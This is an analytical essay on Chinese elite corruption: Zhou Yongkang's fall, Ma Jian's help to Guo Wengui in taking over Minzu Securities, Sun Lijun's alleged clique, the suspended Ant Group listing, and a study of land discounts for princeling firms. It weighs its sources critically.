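*Closing in on Zhou's circle* (Lim and Blanchard, 2014) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by March 2014 the authorities had detained or questioned more than 300 of Zhou's relatives, allies and staff, and that more than 20 of his bodyguards, secretaries and drivers were in custody. When the Party announced an investigation of Zhou that July, few people were left who could help him.

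The same sources said investigators had seized or frozen assets worth at least 90 billion yuan (14.5 billion dollars), mostly bank deposits and bonds. That is almost 700 times the bribes in the verdict, but most of the assets weren't in Zhou's name, and the sources didn't know how much of the money was illegal. They expected the official total to be smaller, to spare the Party embarrassment.

Zhou's trial took place behind closed doors on 22 May 2015, although China's highest court had promised an open one. The trial court gave him a life sentence for taking bribes. It added seven years for abusing his power and four for passing six classified documents to Cao, the fortune teller. The court said he had confessed, but a source had told Lim and Blanchard a year earlier that he was refusing to cooperate and called the case "political persecution".

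Zhou was sentenced about two and a half years after Li Chuncheng was detained, and by the courts' dates the favours had begun more than a decade earlier. The central leadership's delay probably wasn't due to ignorance, because many people handled CNPC's contracts with Zhou's relatives, and a joint committee that included senior Changqing executives managed the Wangtai deal.

A more likely explanation is that nobody could use the state's powers against Zhou while he was in office. Lim and Blanchard describe an unwritten rule that protected serving and retired members of the Standing Committee from prosecution. Analysts told them that Xi would need a consensus among senior and retired leaders to put Zhou on trial. While Zhou sat on the committee, he was one of the nine people whose agreement mattered most.

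The Party also lowered the security chief's rank when Zhou retired. The Standing Committee shrank from nine members to seven, none of whom took the security portfolio, and Zhou's successor at the commission sat only on the larger Politburo. A future security chief would therefore answer to the top leaders rather than be one of them, and would find it harder to block an investigation of his own clients. Officials could still build networks at lower ranks, as Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security, later did inside the police.

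### Did Zhou and Bo plot together?

Zhou supported Bo, according to several press reports. Multiple sources told Lim and Blanchard that Zhou had recommended Bo as the next security chief and had angered Xi and other leaders by opposing Bo's removal. Reuters' sources for the oil investigation said Zhou was also accused of trying to get his supporters into the leadership in 2012 so he could rule from behind the scenes after he retired.

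Even that would be ordinary factional politics, since retired Chinese leaders have often kept influence through people they promoted. The more serious allegation is that the two men tried to seize power, but rumours of a coup attempt in March 2012, the month Bo was removed, have never been confirmed.

Official language on the subject got stronger over the years:

- In March 2015 the Supreme People's Court accused Zhou and Bo of "non-organizational political activities". It didn't explain the phrase, and Xinhua's *SPC uses novel rhetoric in new corruption allegations* (2015) quotes a professor at the Central Party School who had never come across it. An article on the CCDI's website, cited in South China Morning Post's *China's Supreme Court takes aim at disgraced Zhou Yongkang and Bo Xilai*, gave "forming factions" and "spreading rumours" as examples of activities without Party approval.
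- In October 2016 Wang Qishan said that some officials had sought to seize Party and state power.
- In October 2017 Liu Shiyu, the head of the securities regulator, named Bo, Zhou, Ling Jihua, two generals and Sun Zhengcai, another former Party secretary of Chongqing. He said they had "plotted to usurp the party's leadership and seize state power".

Liu made his accusation during a Party congress, in a speech that credited Xi with saving the Party, the army and the country. He cited no dates, meetings or orders, and he didn't say that the six had worked together, though the South China Morning Post's *Coup plotters foiled* treats his accusation as a disclosure about a plot. One of the six, Sun, hadn't yet stood trial.

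The prosecutors didn't pursue the matter either. *China charges former security czar with graft, revealing state secrets* (2015), a Radio Free Asia report, notes that Zhou's indictment left out the political activities that the Supreme People's Court had mentioned weeks earlier. As with Bo's alleged wiretaps, the omission proves little, but it means no court has publicly tested the claim.

Zhou's treatment in 2012 also makes a coup attempt seem less likely. He stayed on the Standing Committee for eight months after Bo's removal and retired on schedule, though press reports disagreed over whether he had lost day-to-day control of the police. Leaving him in office would have been very risky if the leaders believed he had just tried to overthrow them. According to a third-hand claim, Bo's police had tried to tap Zhou's phone, which would be strange if the two men were conspiring.

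All the official statements come from the side that won, which gained from making its rivals look like traitors. On the public evidence, Zhou probably backed Bo, and it is plausible that he wanted to keep power through him, but a plan to take power by force is unproven.

### What happened to the companies

Zhou's fall was a disaster for many of the businessmen around him, but CNPC survived it. Niandai Energy, which had total assets of 1.36 billion yuan at the end of 2012, closed after the investigation began, and a source close to the company said the authorities had seized everything. Cao fled to Taiwan but was later detained, according to a Beijing businessman. At Changqing, investigators detained the finance official who had handled most of the contracts with Niandai, and a planning official who had attended a meeting of the joint committee killed himself.

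CNPC lost much of its senior management, but its Changqing field still produced 24.2 million tons of crude in 2019 and remained China's largest onshore field by oil and gas output. The central leadership could arrest the executives without losing oil production because output didn't depend on Jiang or any other individual. Replacing the managers didn't end the corruption, though. In January 2021 the authorities detained Changqing's head of production, and investigators found millions of yuan in cash at his home, according to Caixin's *Another executive at China's largest oil field probed for graft* (2021).

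Peking University's National School of Development (2016) studied entrepreneurs across the private sector who were caught up in Xi's anti-corruption campaign. It estimates that the authorities investigated or arrested between several and a hundred businesspeople linked to each fallen official. More than 100 officials of at least provincial or ministerial rank had fallen since 2012, so the total number of businesspeople was presumably at least several hundred.

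The researchers link to Zhou's case, among others, the chairmen of a well-known liquor maker and a Chengdu state investment company. They also link He Yan, who had founded a company that made equipment for Beidou, China's satellite navigation system. So even a supplier of strategic technology wasn't safe, though there is no sign that Zhou's network used the technology.

In earlier campaigns, businesspeople who confessed to paying bribes and helped investigators usually escaped punishment, and local governments sometimes protected companies that brought in a lot of money. Prosecutors told the researchers that this no longer worked in serious cases. Some businessmen hid abroad or in a Hong Kong hotel for months. Xu Ming, Bo's old friend, died of illness in prison in December 2015.

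Companies that followed one official from post to post were especially exposed when he fell. The Chuanghong property group started in Jieyang, Guangdong, while Wan Qingliang ran the city. It moved its headquarters to Guangzhou in 2010, the year Wan became mayor there. After Wan fell, the authorities arrested the group's president, and reports of layoffs and bankruptcy followed.

But a company could cooperate with a powerful official and come to no harm. The researchers describe a businessman in Dalian who gave Bo's officials almost no gifts but helped finance the city's prestige projects when Bo was in charge. He prospered during that time and had no trouble after Bo's fall.

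These are selected cases from a report that advises entrepreneurs, so they can't show how often a company fails when its patron falls. They suggest why some clients defend a patron and others don't. Niandai's income came from a contract that only Zhou's friends would have given it, so it stood to lose that income when he fell. The businessman in Dalian had made himself useful to the city, so the next mayor had no obvious reason to punish him.

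## Security officials who worked with companies: Ma Jian and Sun Lijun

Ma Jian became a vice-minister of state security in 2006, and Sun Lijun was a vice-minister of public security until 2020. Both ranked well below Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police from the Standing Committee, but they were much closer to the officers who investigate and detain people. Courts later convicted both of taking bribes to use their posts to help others in business.

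Ma worked with Guo Wengui, a property developer who controlled Beijing Zenith Holdings. A 2014 rich list ranked Guo 74th in China, with 15.5 billion yuan. Much less is publicly known about Sun's dealings with companies, but one press report connects him to an employee of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat.

### The takeover of Minzu Securities

Guo wanted to buy Minzu Securities, a Beijing brokerage. He needed shares held by a state-backed bank in Hebei, the province around Beijing, and by Capital Airports, a state company under the civil aviation regulator. In 2018 a court in Dalian found that Ma had abused his power to threaten and eliminate Zenith's rivals, according to Bloomberg's *China Hits Fugitive Tycoon's Company With $8.7 Billion Fine* (2018).

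Caixin's *Former Staffers of Guo Wengui Confess in Coercive Takeover* (2018) reports testimony on how this worked. Orient Group had first claim on the bank's 6.81 per cent stake. Its chairman, Zhang Hongwei, told the court that Orient had the money ready when a state security official, citing national security, pressed it to give up the deal. Orient dropped out, and Guo bought the stake for 291 million yuan.

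Capital Airports owned a much larger stake of 61.25 per cent. The head of the aviation regulator, Li Jiaxiang, first turned Guo down because he preferred to sell to a financial institution. In a video confession described in Caixin's *Tycoon Guo Wengui’s Power Play in Netting Securities Firm* (2017), Ma said he then met Li and pressed him to accept, again citing national security. Capital Airports went on to set conditions that only Zenith could meet. A Zenith consultant testified that with state security behind Zenith, the airport company "didn't dare to oppose".

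The Beijing Equity Exchange had valued the whole brokerage at 2.5 billion yuan, which would make the airport company's stake worth about 1.53 billion. Guo paid 1.6 billion for it, which Caixin calls a low price. Ma therefore probably helped Guo mainly by keeping out anyone who might have bid more.

That service was worth a lot to Guo. He spent 1.89 billion yuan in total on Minzu, then exchanged it in 2014 for shares in Founder Securities, a larger listed brokerage. By December, those shares had a market value of nearly 20 billion yuan. The court put Zenith's illegal gains at 11.9 billion yuan.

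National security was a useful pretext because the ministry's work is secret and a rival bidder couldn't check whether the reason was real. Even some of Ma's officers may not have known whether it was. A source close to Minzu recalled that the state security officials who visited shareholders were friendly, introduced themselves and said Guo's company was their partner. Intelligence services sometimes work through businesses, so a junior officer could have believed he was on official duty.

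### Ma's help against Guo's accusers

Guo's former business partner Qu Long told the CCDI that Guo and Ma were using state security to win the deal. Qu said state security offices had sent official letters asking the aviation authorities to sell to Guo cheaply.

Hebei police detained Qu in Beijing in March 2011, shortly after his complaint, on suspicion of illegally possessing guns. His family said more than ten people took him away, including a mid-level state security official and several of Guo's employees. According to Caixin's *Tycoon Said to Bring Down a Deputy Mayor* (2015), Guo completed the transfer of the airport company's shares the next day. A month later, a Hebei court sentenced Qu to 15 years in prison for embezzling 855 million yuan.

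Ma said in his video that he had asked Zhang Yue to investigate Qu. Zhang headed the Party commission that oversaw Hebei's police, prosecutors and courts, none of which answered to Ma's ministry. With Zhang's help, Ma and Guo could have people arrested as well as threaten them.

Qu also wrote that Guo had phoned him to say he knew all about the report to the CCDI. If that is true, somebody had leaked a confidential complaint to its target. Qu may still have been guilty of embezzlement, though his wife told Caixin in 2017 that China's highest court had begun to review the case. The CCDI didn't detain Ma until January 2015, almost four years after Qu's complaint.

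Xie Jiansheng, a creditor, had a similar story. Xie had accused a businessman of fraud, and police in Jiaozuo, a city in Henan province, detained the man. Xie said Ma then sent officials to tell the police that the suspect was a special agent of the state, and they let him go. Prosecutors reopened the case after Xie complained to a central inspection team. But then the authorities began investigating the police officer in charge of the case for graft, and Xie fled to Canada to avoid arrest for paying bribes.

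Ma also said he had ordered security departments to delete online posts that criticised Guo, and had sent officials to threaten a reporter and a newspaper. He said his influence helped Guo avoid hundreds of millions of yuan in fines for breaking building rules.

### What Guo paid, and how good the evidence is

The Dalian court found that Ma took bribes worth 109 million yuan (15.8 million dollars) for helping Guo and Zenith between 1999 and 2014 (Brown 2018, *Ex-Vice Minister of State Security Ma Jian Gets Life in Prison*). He and his family made another 49 million yuan from insider trading related to the Minzu deal.

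In his video, Ma gave a lower figure of just over 60 million yuan. He said Guo gave him two properties in Hong Kong and more than 3 million yuan in cash, and lent his family the money to buy six apartments and ten offices in Guo's developments. Guo later bought these back, which left the family 20 million yuan better off. Guo also paid for family trips, work on Ma's house and Ma's daughter's rent in America.

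On its own, the video is poor evidence. Its recording date is unclear, and it appeared online in April 2017, when Ma was in custody, on the same day that China's foreign ministry announced an Interpol notice for Guo. The five Zenith and Minzu employees who testified were defendants, and the court gave them suspended sentences partly because they had confessed. Orient's chairman is a better witness because he wasn't on trial, although he had lost a deal to Guo.

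The sources also disagree about when the two men started working together. The court dated the first favours to 1999, Guo says they met in 2004 through security work for the Beijing Olympics, and one of Caixin's sources said Zhang Yue introduced them around 2006. Even if they started around 2006, the partnership lasted about eight years.

### The fall of Liu Zhihua

A Beijing vice-mayor, Liu Zhihua, lost his job in 2006 after refusing to help Guo recover a plot of land. One of Guo's companies had bought the plot, near the future Olympic park, for 360 million yuan in 2002. The city took it back in 2005 because the company hadn't paid in full. Guo asked Liu, who was in charge of land use and Olympic projects, to reverse the decision.

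In May 2006 two other companies bought the land for 1.76 billion yuan. Two weeks later, the authorities detained Liu and the chairman of one of the buyers for corruption. The city cancelled the sale that September, and Guo's company soon got the land back for the original 360 million.

Caixin's unnamed sources said that Guo had reported Liu to the central government and supplied a 60-minute video of Liu making corrupt deals and having affairs. Several said that Ma, then an assistant to the minister, had helped Guo get the video.

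Guo gave a different account in an interview with Gan, in *Chinese tycoon denies colluding with disgraced senior spy Ma Jian*. He said he did report Liu, but that Ma only put him in touch with the CCDI after other departments had turned him away. The court findings reported by Brown and by Xinhua's *Former vice state security minister sentenced to life for graft* don't mention Liu, so Ma's part in getting the video remains an allegation.

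Even in Guo's version, a state security official helped a developer report Liu, who had refused the developer a favour. Liu may well have been corrupt, and the CCDI only had to act on accurate evidence from someone with a private motive, without being part of any plot itself.

### How the partnership ended

Guo fell out with Li You, the head of Founder Group, soon after Minzu and Founder Securities merged in August 2014. Guo wanted five seats on the brokerage's board, and Founder refused. Li then wrote to the authorities, accusing Guo of wrongdoing. Police detained Li on 4 January 2015, and investigators detained Ma around three days later.

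It is unclear whether Li's letters led to Ma's detention. Guo had already left China in 2014, reportedly to avoid the corruption investigations that were about to reach Ma, so the CCDI might have detained Ma even without the letters. Guo told Gan that he was in New York to treat an old leg injury and would soon return.

In October 2018 the Dalian court fined Zenith 60 billion yuan, about five times the illegal gains it had found. That December it sentenced Ma to life in prison. He pleaded guilty, and the court said his sentence was lighter because he had confessed and returned the bribes, according to Arkansas Online's *Ex-Chinese security official gets life*.

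Guo stayed in the United States and became a critic of the Party. In 2017 he began accusing senior officials of corruption, and Chinese state media published stories to discredit him, as Fortune (2017) reported. A New York jury convicted him in July 2024 on nine of 12 charges, including fraud and money laundering. On 29 June 2026 a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $889 million. He intends to appeal, according to Caixin's *Fugitive Chinese Billionaire Guo Wengui Sentenced to 30 Years* (2026).

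Michigan Public's *Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui gets 30 years in U.S. prison* (2026) reports the view of Guo's lawyers that the Party pursued him because he had exposed corrupt officials. Guo denies the Chinese accusations, which include bribery and kidnapping. The American case concerned money he raised from his followers between 2018 and 2023. That case makes him a less credible witness but doesn't establish anything about his deals with Ma.

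### Sun Lijun's "political clique"

The authorities put Sun under investigation in April 2020, and the Party expelled him on 30 September 2021. The CCDI accused him of "cultivating personal power and forming an interest group" whose members had taken control of a key department, according to Bloomberg's *China Expels Former Vice Minister of Public Security on Probe*. Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Accuses Former Top Security Official of 'Takeover' Bid* reports that the CCDI also accused him of holding confidential materials.

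In September 2022 courts sentenced five other members of what state media called his clique. Yang (2022), in *Ex-security official given sentence for corruption*, a report in the state-run China Daily, lists their former posts:

- Fu Zhenghua, minister of justice and before that a deputy national police chief
- Wang Like, head of the Party commission overseeing police and courts in Jiangsu, a province next to Shanghai
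- Gong Daoan, police chief of Shanghai
- Deng Huilin, police chief of Chongqing, the job Wang Lijun had held under Bo Xilai
- Liu Xinyun, police chief of Shanxi province

Fu and Wang Like received death sentences with a two-year reprieve. The sentences for the group started at 14 years in prison.

A court in Changchun gave Sun a suspended death sentence on 23 September 2022, and he will spend the rest of his life in prison. It found that he had taken more than 646 million yuan (91 million dollars) in bribes between 2001 and April 2020, about six times as much as Ma. In return, he had helped people with their businesses, promotions and criminal cases. He had also arranged stock trades in 2018 that saved others from losses of more than 145 million yuan, and he had illegally owned two guns.

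State television's report of the verdict didn't mention Sun's political dealings, as Bloomberg's *China Security Official Gets Life Imprisonment as Xi Crushes ‘Political Clique’* (2022) points out. The accusation that he formed a clique came from the Party, which had broadcast a documentary about the group before any of its members stood trial. But Sun pleaded guilty to taking bribes, and the court found that he had helped several people get promoted. This is fairly good evidence that he had some kind of network, though it is much less clear what he wanted it for.

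In September 2022 the Party expelled Liu Yanping, a former top corruption investigator from the Ministry of State Security, and the CCDI said he had joined Sun's "political gang", according to The Vibes' *Beijing expels ex-national security official from Communist Party* (2022). If the accusation is true, Sun had an ally among the people responsible for investigating officials like Ma.

Both cases are evidence against unitary leverage, because the officials who should have policed businesses were taking money to help them. The centre eventually caught Ma and Sun, but by then, going by the courts' dates, Ma had been taking bribes for about 15 years and Sun for about 19.

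### Zhang Feng and the WeChat data

In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's anti-corruption investigators were holding Zhang Feng, a Tencent employee. The full text is in Fox Business' *Tencent executive held by China over links to corruption case*. Unnamed people told the newspaper that Zhang had been under investigation since early 2020, on suspicion of giving Sun personal data from WeChat without authorisation. Investigators were still trying to find out what kind of data he might have shared and how Sun might have used it.

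Tencent confirmed that Zhang was under investigation but said the case involved "allegations of personal corruption" and had nothing to do with WeChat. It also said he had never been a senior executive or a manager, but the city government of Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, had called him a Tencent vice-president when he met its mayor in 2018. The city may have got his title wrong, or Zhang may have exaggerated it.

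No charge or verdict against Zhang has become public since, and Yang's account of Sun's conviction doesn't mention WeChat. The allegation therefore rests on unnamed sources describing a suspicion. Tencent's denial that anyone had leaked its users' data may be true, though the company had a commercial reason to make it.

Zhang's background makes the story more plausible. He had spent most of his career in the central Party department that oversees senior appointments, and he joined Tencent in 2018 to handle its relations with ministries in Beijing. Companies hire people like him because they know officials, which also makes it easy for officials to ask them for favours. But he wasn't an engineer, and it is unclear how he would have obtained WeChat data.

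The authorities can demand data from Tencent, so it's unclear why a vice-minister of police would need a contact there. One possible reason is that a formal request leaves a record that other officials might see, which would matter if the target was a colleague or a rival. This is speculation, because the newspaper didn't report whose data was involved.

If the allegation is true, Sun needed only one employee who could obtain the data, not an alliance with Tencent's leaders. Nobody has accused Pony Ma, the company's founder, of wrongdoing, and a person familiar with the matter told the Taipei Times that he wasn't under investigation.

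Large companies also can't vouch for all their staff. Tencent found more than 70 cases of internal corruption in a year and dismissed over 90 people, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Steps Up Internal Controls, Dismisses Over 90 Staff for Corruption Violations*, published in January 2026. Two of the 19 major cases it disclosed were in the group that runs WeChat. The cases involved offences such as bribery and embezzlement, rather than passing data to officials. Still, they suggest a company could be loyal to the centre while some of its employees work for someone else.

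### Mutual endangerment

Ma and Guo worked together for years, although each could have sent the other to prison. Rithmire and Chen (2021), in *The Emergence of Mafia-like Business Systems in China*, call this kind of relationship mutual endangerment, in which each side knows damaging things about the other. They studied large private business groups that they think resemble mafias more than ordinary firms. These groups grow by plunder and by hiding what they own, and mutual endangerment helps them survive.

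Rithmire develops the idea in her later book *Precarious Ties*. According to a summary by NCUSCR, an American organisation that works on relations with China, business and political elites in China and Indonesia deeply distrust each other, so they get involved in illegal dealings together as a guarantee of safety. Guo may have taken this further than most. Caixin's sources said he secretly filmed officials enjoying luxury and having affairs to blackmail them later.

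The idea implies that partners keep quiet while both feel safe and start talking when one of them is caught. For example, an official might think that silence carries a 5 per cent risk of a 20-year sentence, while confessing would mean ten years for certain. Silence then means one year in prison on average, so he says nothing. Once investigators detain him, the risk might rise to 90 per cent. Silence would then mean 18 years on average, so confessing would be the better choice.

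A partner who escapes abroad can talk without going to a Chinese prison, but he may stay quiet as long as he hopes to return or to keep his property in China.

The two cases mostly fit. Ma and the five employees confessed in custody and got lighter sentences. Sun gave information about other major crimes, which the court counted in his favour. Guo denied everything in 2015, when he said he was going home, and only began his public attacks two years later. Gan's *Billionaire in exile Guo Wengui, who once toppled Beijing vice mayor* reported that Fu Zhenghua was one of the people Guo accused in 2017. Fu's later conviction doesn't show that Guo's particular claims about him were true.

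Qu Long and Li You, former business partners of Guo who had quarrelled with him, reported him before anyone was caught. They presumably had less to lose by doing so than Ma did, though Qu went to prison and Li was soon detained.

These cases are a weak test of the idea. Suspects in Chinese custody have strong reasons to confess whether or not they share secrets with anyone. The known cases are also the ones in which the arrangement broke down, so nobody can say how many similar pairs are still keeping quiet.

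The risk of exposure probably also depends on how many people know about the arrangement. The Minzu takeover involved Zenith's staff, rival bidders, the airport company and state security officers, and any of them could have revealed it. Far fewer people would be able to expose an official who had a single contact inside a company.

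## Ant Group and the political families among its investors

Guo Wengui paid Ma Jian with property and cash, which both men had to hide. A fast-growing technology company can enrich a political family more openly, by letting the family buy shares before the company lists on a stock exchange. The purchase can be legal and doesn't have to be a reward for any particular favour. The two sides therefore don't need to hold damaging secrets about each other, as they would in mutual endangerment.

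The best-known example is Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and was founded by Jack Ma, who also founded the e-commerce company Alibaba. In November 2020 Ant was about to raise roughly $35 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the world's biggest stock market listing. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing two days before trading was due to start. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Kanebridge News republished, that one reason for the suspension was that political families stood to profit.

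### How a stake in Ant could make a family rich

Ant raised money by selling shares privately, as AI start-ups do today. According to Caixin's *Who Will Get Rich or Richer from Ant Group's $30 Billion IPO?* (2020), investors valued the company at $45 billion in 2015 and $150 billion in 2018. The listing would have valued it at more than $300 billion, so someone who bought in 2018 would have roughly doubled their money in two years.

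Only investors whom Ant accepted could make that profit. A family could spend it on anything, including maintaining a network of officials, though nobody has shown that Ant's investors did so.

Ant's value also depended on its regulators. The company made loans without following the capital rules that apply to banks, which left more profit for its shareholders. Its investors therefore had a reason to want officials not to impose those rules. The Journal doesn't report that any of the political families lobbied for this.

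### Who owned Ant before the listing

Ma controlled Ant with a fairly small economic stake in it. Yang (2020) explains in *Revealed*, using the prospectus, that two partnerships holding shares for employees, Hangzhou Junhan and Hangzhou Junao, owned 29.86 and 20.66 per cent of the company. A third firm, Hangzhou Yunbo, managed both partnerships and so controlled 50.52 per cent of Ant. Ma owned 34 per cent of Yunbo, and an agreement with its three other owners gave him the final say over how it used the Ant shares.

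Asia Business Daily's *Ant Group "Rumors of Pressure to Sell Shares to Ma Yun Are Not True"* puts Ma's own stake in Ant at 10 per cent. If that figure is right, he controlled about five times as many shares as he owned.

Alibaba held another 32.65 per cent, and more than 70 outside investors shared most of the rest. Many belonged to the state, including the national social security fund, the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation, China Construction Bank and several insurers. The social security fund had bought its shares in 2015 at a 20 per cent discount. Other investors included private tycoons, such as Guo Guangchang of the conglomerate Fosun, and foreign funds from Singapore, Canada and the Gulf.

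Ma offered stakes to state investors to fend off regulatory pressure, according to the Journal. Its sources said that having these investors helped the listing application get through the securities regulators, who approved it in a month. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist, told the newspaper that Ma was politically savvy, but that this wouldn't have mattered if he "hadn't made them all rich."

Two of the investors had ties to Jiang Zemin, a former top leader. Xi had purged many of Jiang's allies. One of the two was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by Jiang's grandson, Jiang Zhicheng. The grandson had known Ma for years, and in 2012 he helped Ma negotiate a $7.1 billion deal to buy back half of Yahoo's stake in Alibaba. Boyu and three state-backed investors put up part of the money and received nearly 5 per cent of Alibaba. The value of that stake rose sharply when Alibaba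 listed in New York two years later.

The Journal used commercial records to trace Boyu's holding in Ant through several layers:

1. Boyu, which was based in Hong Kong, set up a subsidiary in Shanghai.
2. The subsidiary invested in another Shanghai firm.
3. That firm invested in a private-equity firm called Beijing Jingguan Investment Center.
4. Beijing Jingguan bought shares in Ant in 2016 and 2018, which gave it nearly 1 per cent of the company.

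The prospectus listed Beijing Jingguan among Ant's ten largest shareholders but didn't mention Boyu's connection to it. Boyu may have invested through layers of companies to conceal its stake, or because it was offshore and Chinese rules at the time restricted offshore ownership of payment companies. Ant told the newspaper that its prospectus and public registration records fully disclosed its shareholding structure. Ant's statement and the newspaper's account could both be accurate, since a reader could find Boyu by following the registration records from one company to the next.

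At the planned valuation, Beijing Jingguan's stake would have been worth almost $3 billion, roughly a thousand times what the court found Xu Ming had given Bo Xilai's family. This comparison overstates the gain, because Beijing Jingguan had paid for its shares and may have had other investors besides Boyu. It is unclear how much would have reached Jiang Zhicheng himself.

The other investor was Li Botan, the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, a Jiang ally who sat on the Politburo Standing Committee until 2012. Li's company, Beijing Zhaode, invested through three layers of vehicles, according to The Hindu's *‘Political links’ led to China blocking Jack Ma's record IPO*. Li also helped set up the Maotai Club, a private club near the Forbidden City where leaders' relatives and their patrons used to meet.

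A 1 per cent stake carries about 1 per cent of the votes, so these families could profit from Ant but not direct it. An official who wanted Ant's help would have had to persuade or pressure Ma. Ma doesn't seem to have sided with any faction, since he let state funds, tycoons and foreigners invest alongside the two families. Partly to please the top leadership, he even planned to list Ant on Shanghai's STAR Market, which had been set up on Xi's orders.

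### Three explanations for the halted listing

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Securities regulators approve the application |
| Late August | Ant publishes its prospectus |
| Weeks before the listing | Central officials investigate Ant's owners, according to unnamed sources |
| 24 October | Ma attacks financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai |
| 2 November | Four regulators summon Ma and two Ant executives |
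| 3 November | The Shanghai exchange suspends the listing |
| 5 November | Planned first day of trading |

The official explanation is financial risk. Ant had lent to almost half a billion people, but state-owned banks supplied most of the money and carried most of the risk. If a bank put up 95 yuan of a 100-yuan loan and Ant put up five, the bank would lose up to 95 yuan in a default, though Ant had earned money from arranging the whole loan.

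China Daily reported that the regulators who met Ma included the central bank and the banking and securities commissions. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, according to Fortune (2020). The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange cited that meeting and the changing rules in its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), and said Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. The exchange later added in its *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) that the rule changes could significantly affect how Ant made its profits.

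Regulators' later actions also fit a concern about financial risk. They made Ant restructure as a financial company, and their investigation ended in July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan on Ant and its affiliates (Fortune, 2023). But financial risk doesn't explain why the authorities waited so long to intervene. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* points out that Beijing had been drawing up rules for companies like Ant for months. Officials could have held up the application in the summer instead of approving it.

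Ma's speech explains the timing better. He said that regulators were holding back innovation and accused the banks of a "pawn-shop mentality", as quoted by Finextra. Some of the officials he angered were in the room. Regulators summoned him nine days later. Ma also suffered personally. He rarely appeared in public in the following months and gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

But the speech can't be the whole explanation either, because the new lending rules and the reported investigation of Ant's owners were under way before Ma spoke.

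**Rival families.** More than a dozen officials and government advisers told the Journal that Ant's ownership was another important reason for halting the listing. They said Xi based his decision on both the ownership investigation and Ma's speech, and that he had little interest in letting the listing enrich leaders' relatives.

One piece of on-the-record evidence from before the suspension is a speech that Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, gave in Beijing on the same day as Ma's. He complained that some companies had expanded blindly into finance and that their "shareholding structure and organizational structure are complex". People close to the central bank said he meant Ant. Still, Pan didn't mention political families, and a bank supervisor has ordinary reasons to worry about who owns a lender and where the owners got their money.

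Earlier reporting on Boyu also weakens the officials' account. In August 2020, more than two months before the suspension, Caixin named Boyu as an investor in Ant and identified Boyu's founder as Jiang Zemin's grandson. The investigation may have revealed how Boyu's holding worked, or led to Li Botan, but Xi hardly needed it to learn that Jiang's family was involved.

Euromoney was sceptical for a different reason, writing that the Journal's story "is well-sourced, but it also feels like spin". A banker thought that financial officials wanted their work to look consistent with Xi's political aims. The Journal had more than a dozen sources, but they could all have had that motive.

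The timing doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because all three possible motives existed by 24 October. Financial risk is the best documented and explains what regulators did to the business. The speech probably explains why they acted that week. Fear of enriching rival families is plausible as an additional motive, but suspending the listing was a clumsy way to act on it, because the families kept their shares and the national pension fund was also denied a profit.

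Ant said in December 2024 that it still had no plans to go public, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Denies IPO Rumors* (2024).

Whatever the motive, the centre stopped the deal in ten days and Ant complied, which is good evidence for unitary leverage. The summer approval is weaker evidence against it, because some parts of the state had approved the listing and others had invested in it while the central bank was already worried about the company.

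### Zhou Jiangyong and his brother's companies

In 2018 Zhou Jiangyong, who was not part of Zhou Yongkang's network, became Party secretary of Hangzhou, where Ant and Alibaba have their headquarters. On 21 August 2021 the CCDI announced that it was investigating him. The CCDI didn't name any company, as Fortune (2021) noted, but it planned a broad review of local officials' dealings with business.

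Rumours spread online that a senior Hangzhou official had bought Ant shares before the planned listing. *Ant Group denies rumors about govt official buying shares* (Cheng, 2021) reports that Ant denied this the next day, said its listing process had been lawful and transparent, and threatened legal action.

On 19 January 2022, a state television series on corruption aired new allegations about Zhou, accusing unnamed companies of paying off his younger brother in exchange for favours. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) found a possible link to Ant in company records, which showed that an Ant subsidiary, Yunxin Venture Capital, had invested in two subway payment companies that the brother controlled. Ant didn't immediately respond to the news outlet's request for comment, and its denial five months earlier had dealt only with the share rumour.

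TechNode (2022), citing Nikkei Asia, added that an Ant affiliate bought two plots of land in Hangzhou at a discount in 2019, after the investments in the brother's companies. The sequence looks like an exchange of favours, but the investments and the land purchase each have an innocent explanation. A payment company has an obvious interest in subway tickets, and *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (Manso, 2026) explains that local governments sometimes sell industrial land cheaply to attract companies they want.

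A week after the broadcast, the Party expelled Zhou. The CCDI said he had "colluded with capital, and supported the disorderly expansion of capital" (translation by The Diplomat, 2022). Xi had used the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital" in his crackdown on technology companies, and Zhou was the first official expelled over it, according to The China Project's *Life in prison for ex-Hangzhou Party boss Zhou Jiangyong*.

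The state magazine China Economic Weekly then published an article on which capital Zhou had helped, describing Yunxin's stake in one of the brother's companies. Wen Zhao, an independent journalist in Toronto, thought the authorities were using the media to damage Ma's reputation.

The court was much less specific about companies. In July 2023 it gave Zhou a suspended death sentence for taking bribes worth 182 million yuan (about $25 million). It found that he had helped companies and individuals win construction projects and obtain land, and had assisted with their legal cases (Yang, 2023, *Ex-Hangzhou Party chief sentenced for graft*). Deccan Herald adds that he took the bribes himself or through relatives. The bribes began in 2001, according to Caixin's *Former Party Chief of Hangzhou Gets Suspended Death Sentence for Bribery* (2023), so most of the 20-year period was before he ran Hangzhou.

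Zhou had pleaded guilty, and the verdict broadly supports what state television said about his family and cheap land. But it doesn't support the claim that Ant was one of the companies that paid, because the ruling didn't name any financial technology company. The investments and land purchases behind the link to Ant are real, but the reason for them is inferred.

### What a connection is worth: the study of land sales

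*Busting the “Princelings”* (Chen and Kung, 2019) examines whether connections usually earn a discount on land, which one company's deals can't show. It covers over a million land sales between 2004 and 2016, in which local governments were the only sellers. It compares the prices paid by "princeling" firms, those with ties to the families of Politburo members, with the prices other buyers paid.

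They controlled for the quality and size of each plot, the method of sale, and the city, year and permitted use. In one version, they looked only at plots within 500 metres of a plot that a princeling firm had bought. They estimated that princeling firms paid 57 per cent less than other buyers for comparable land in that version (a coefficient of −0.844 on the logarithm of price).

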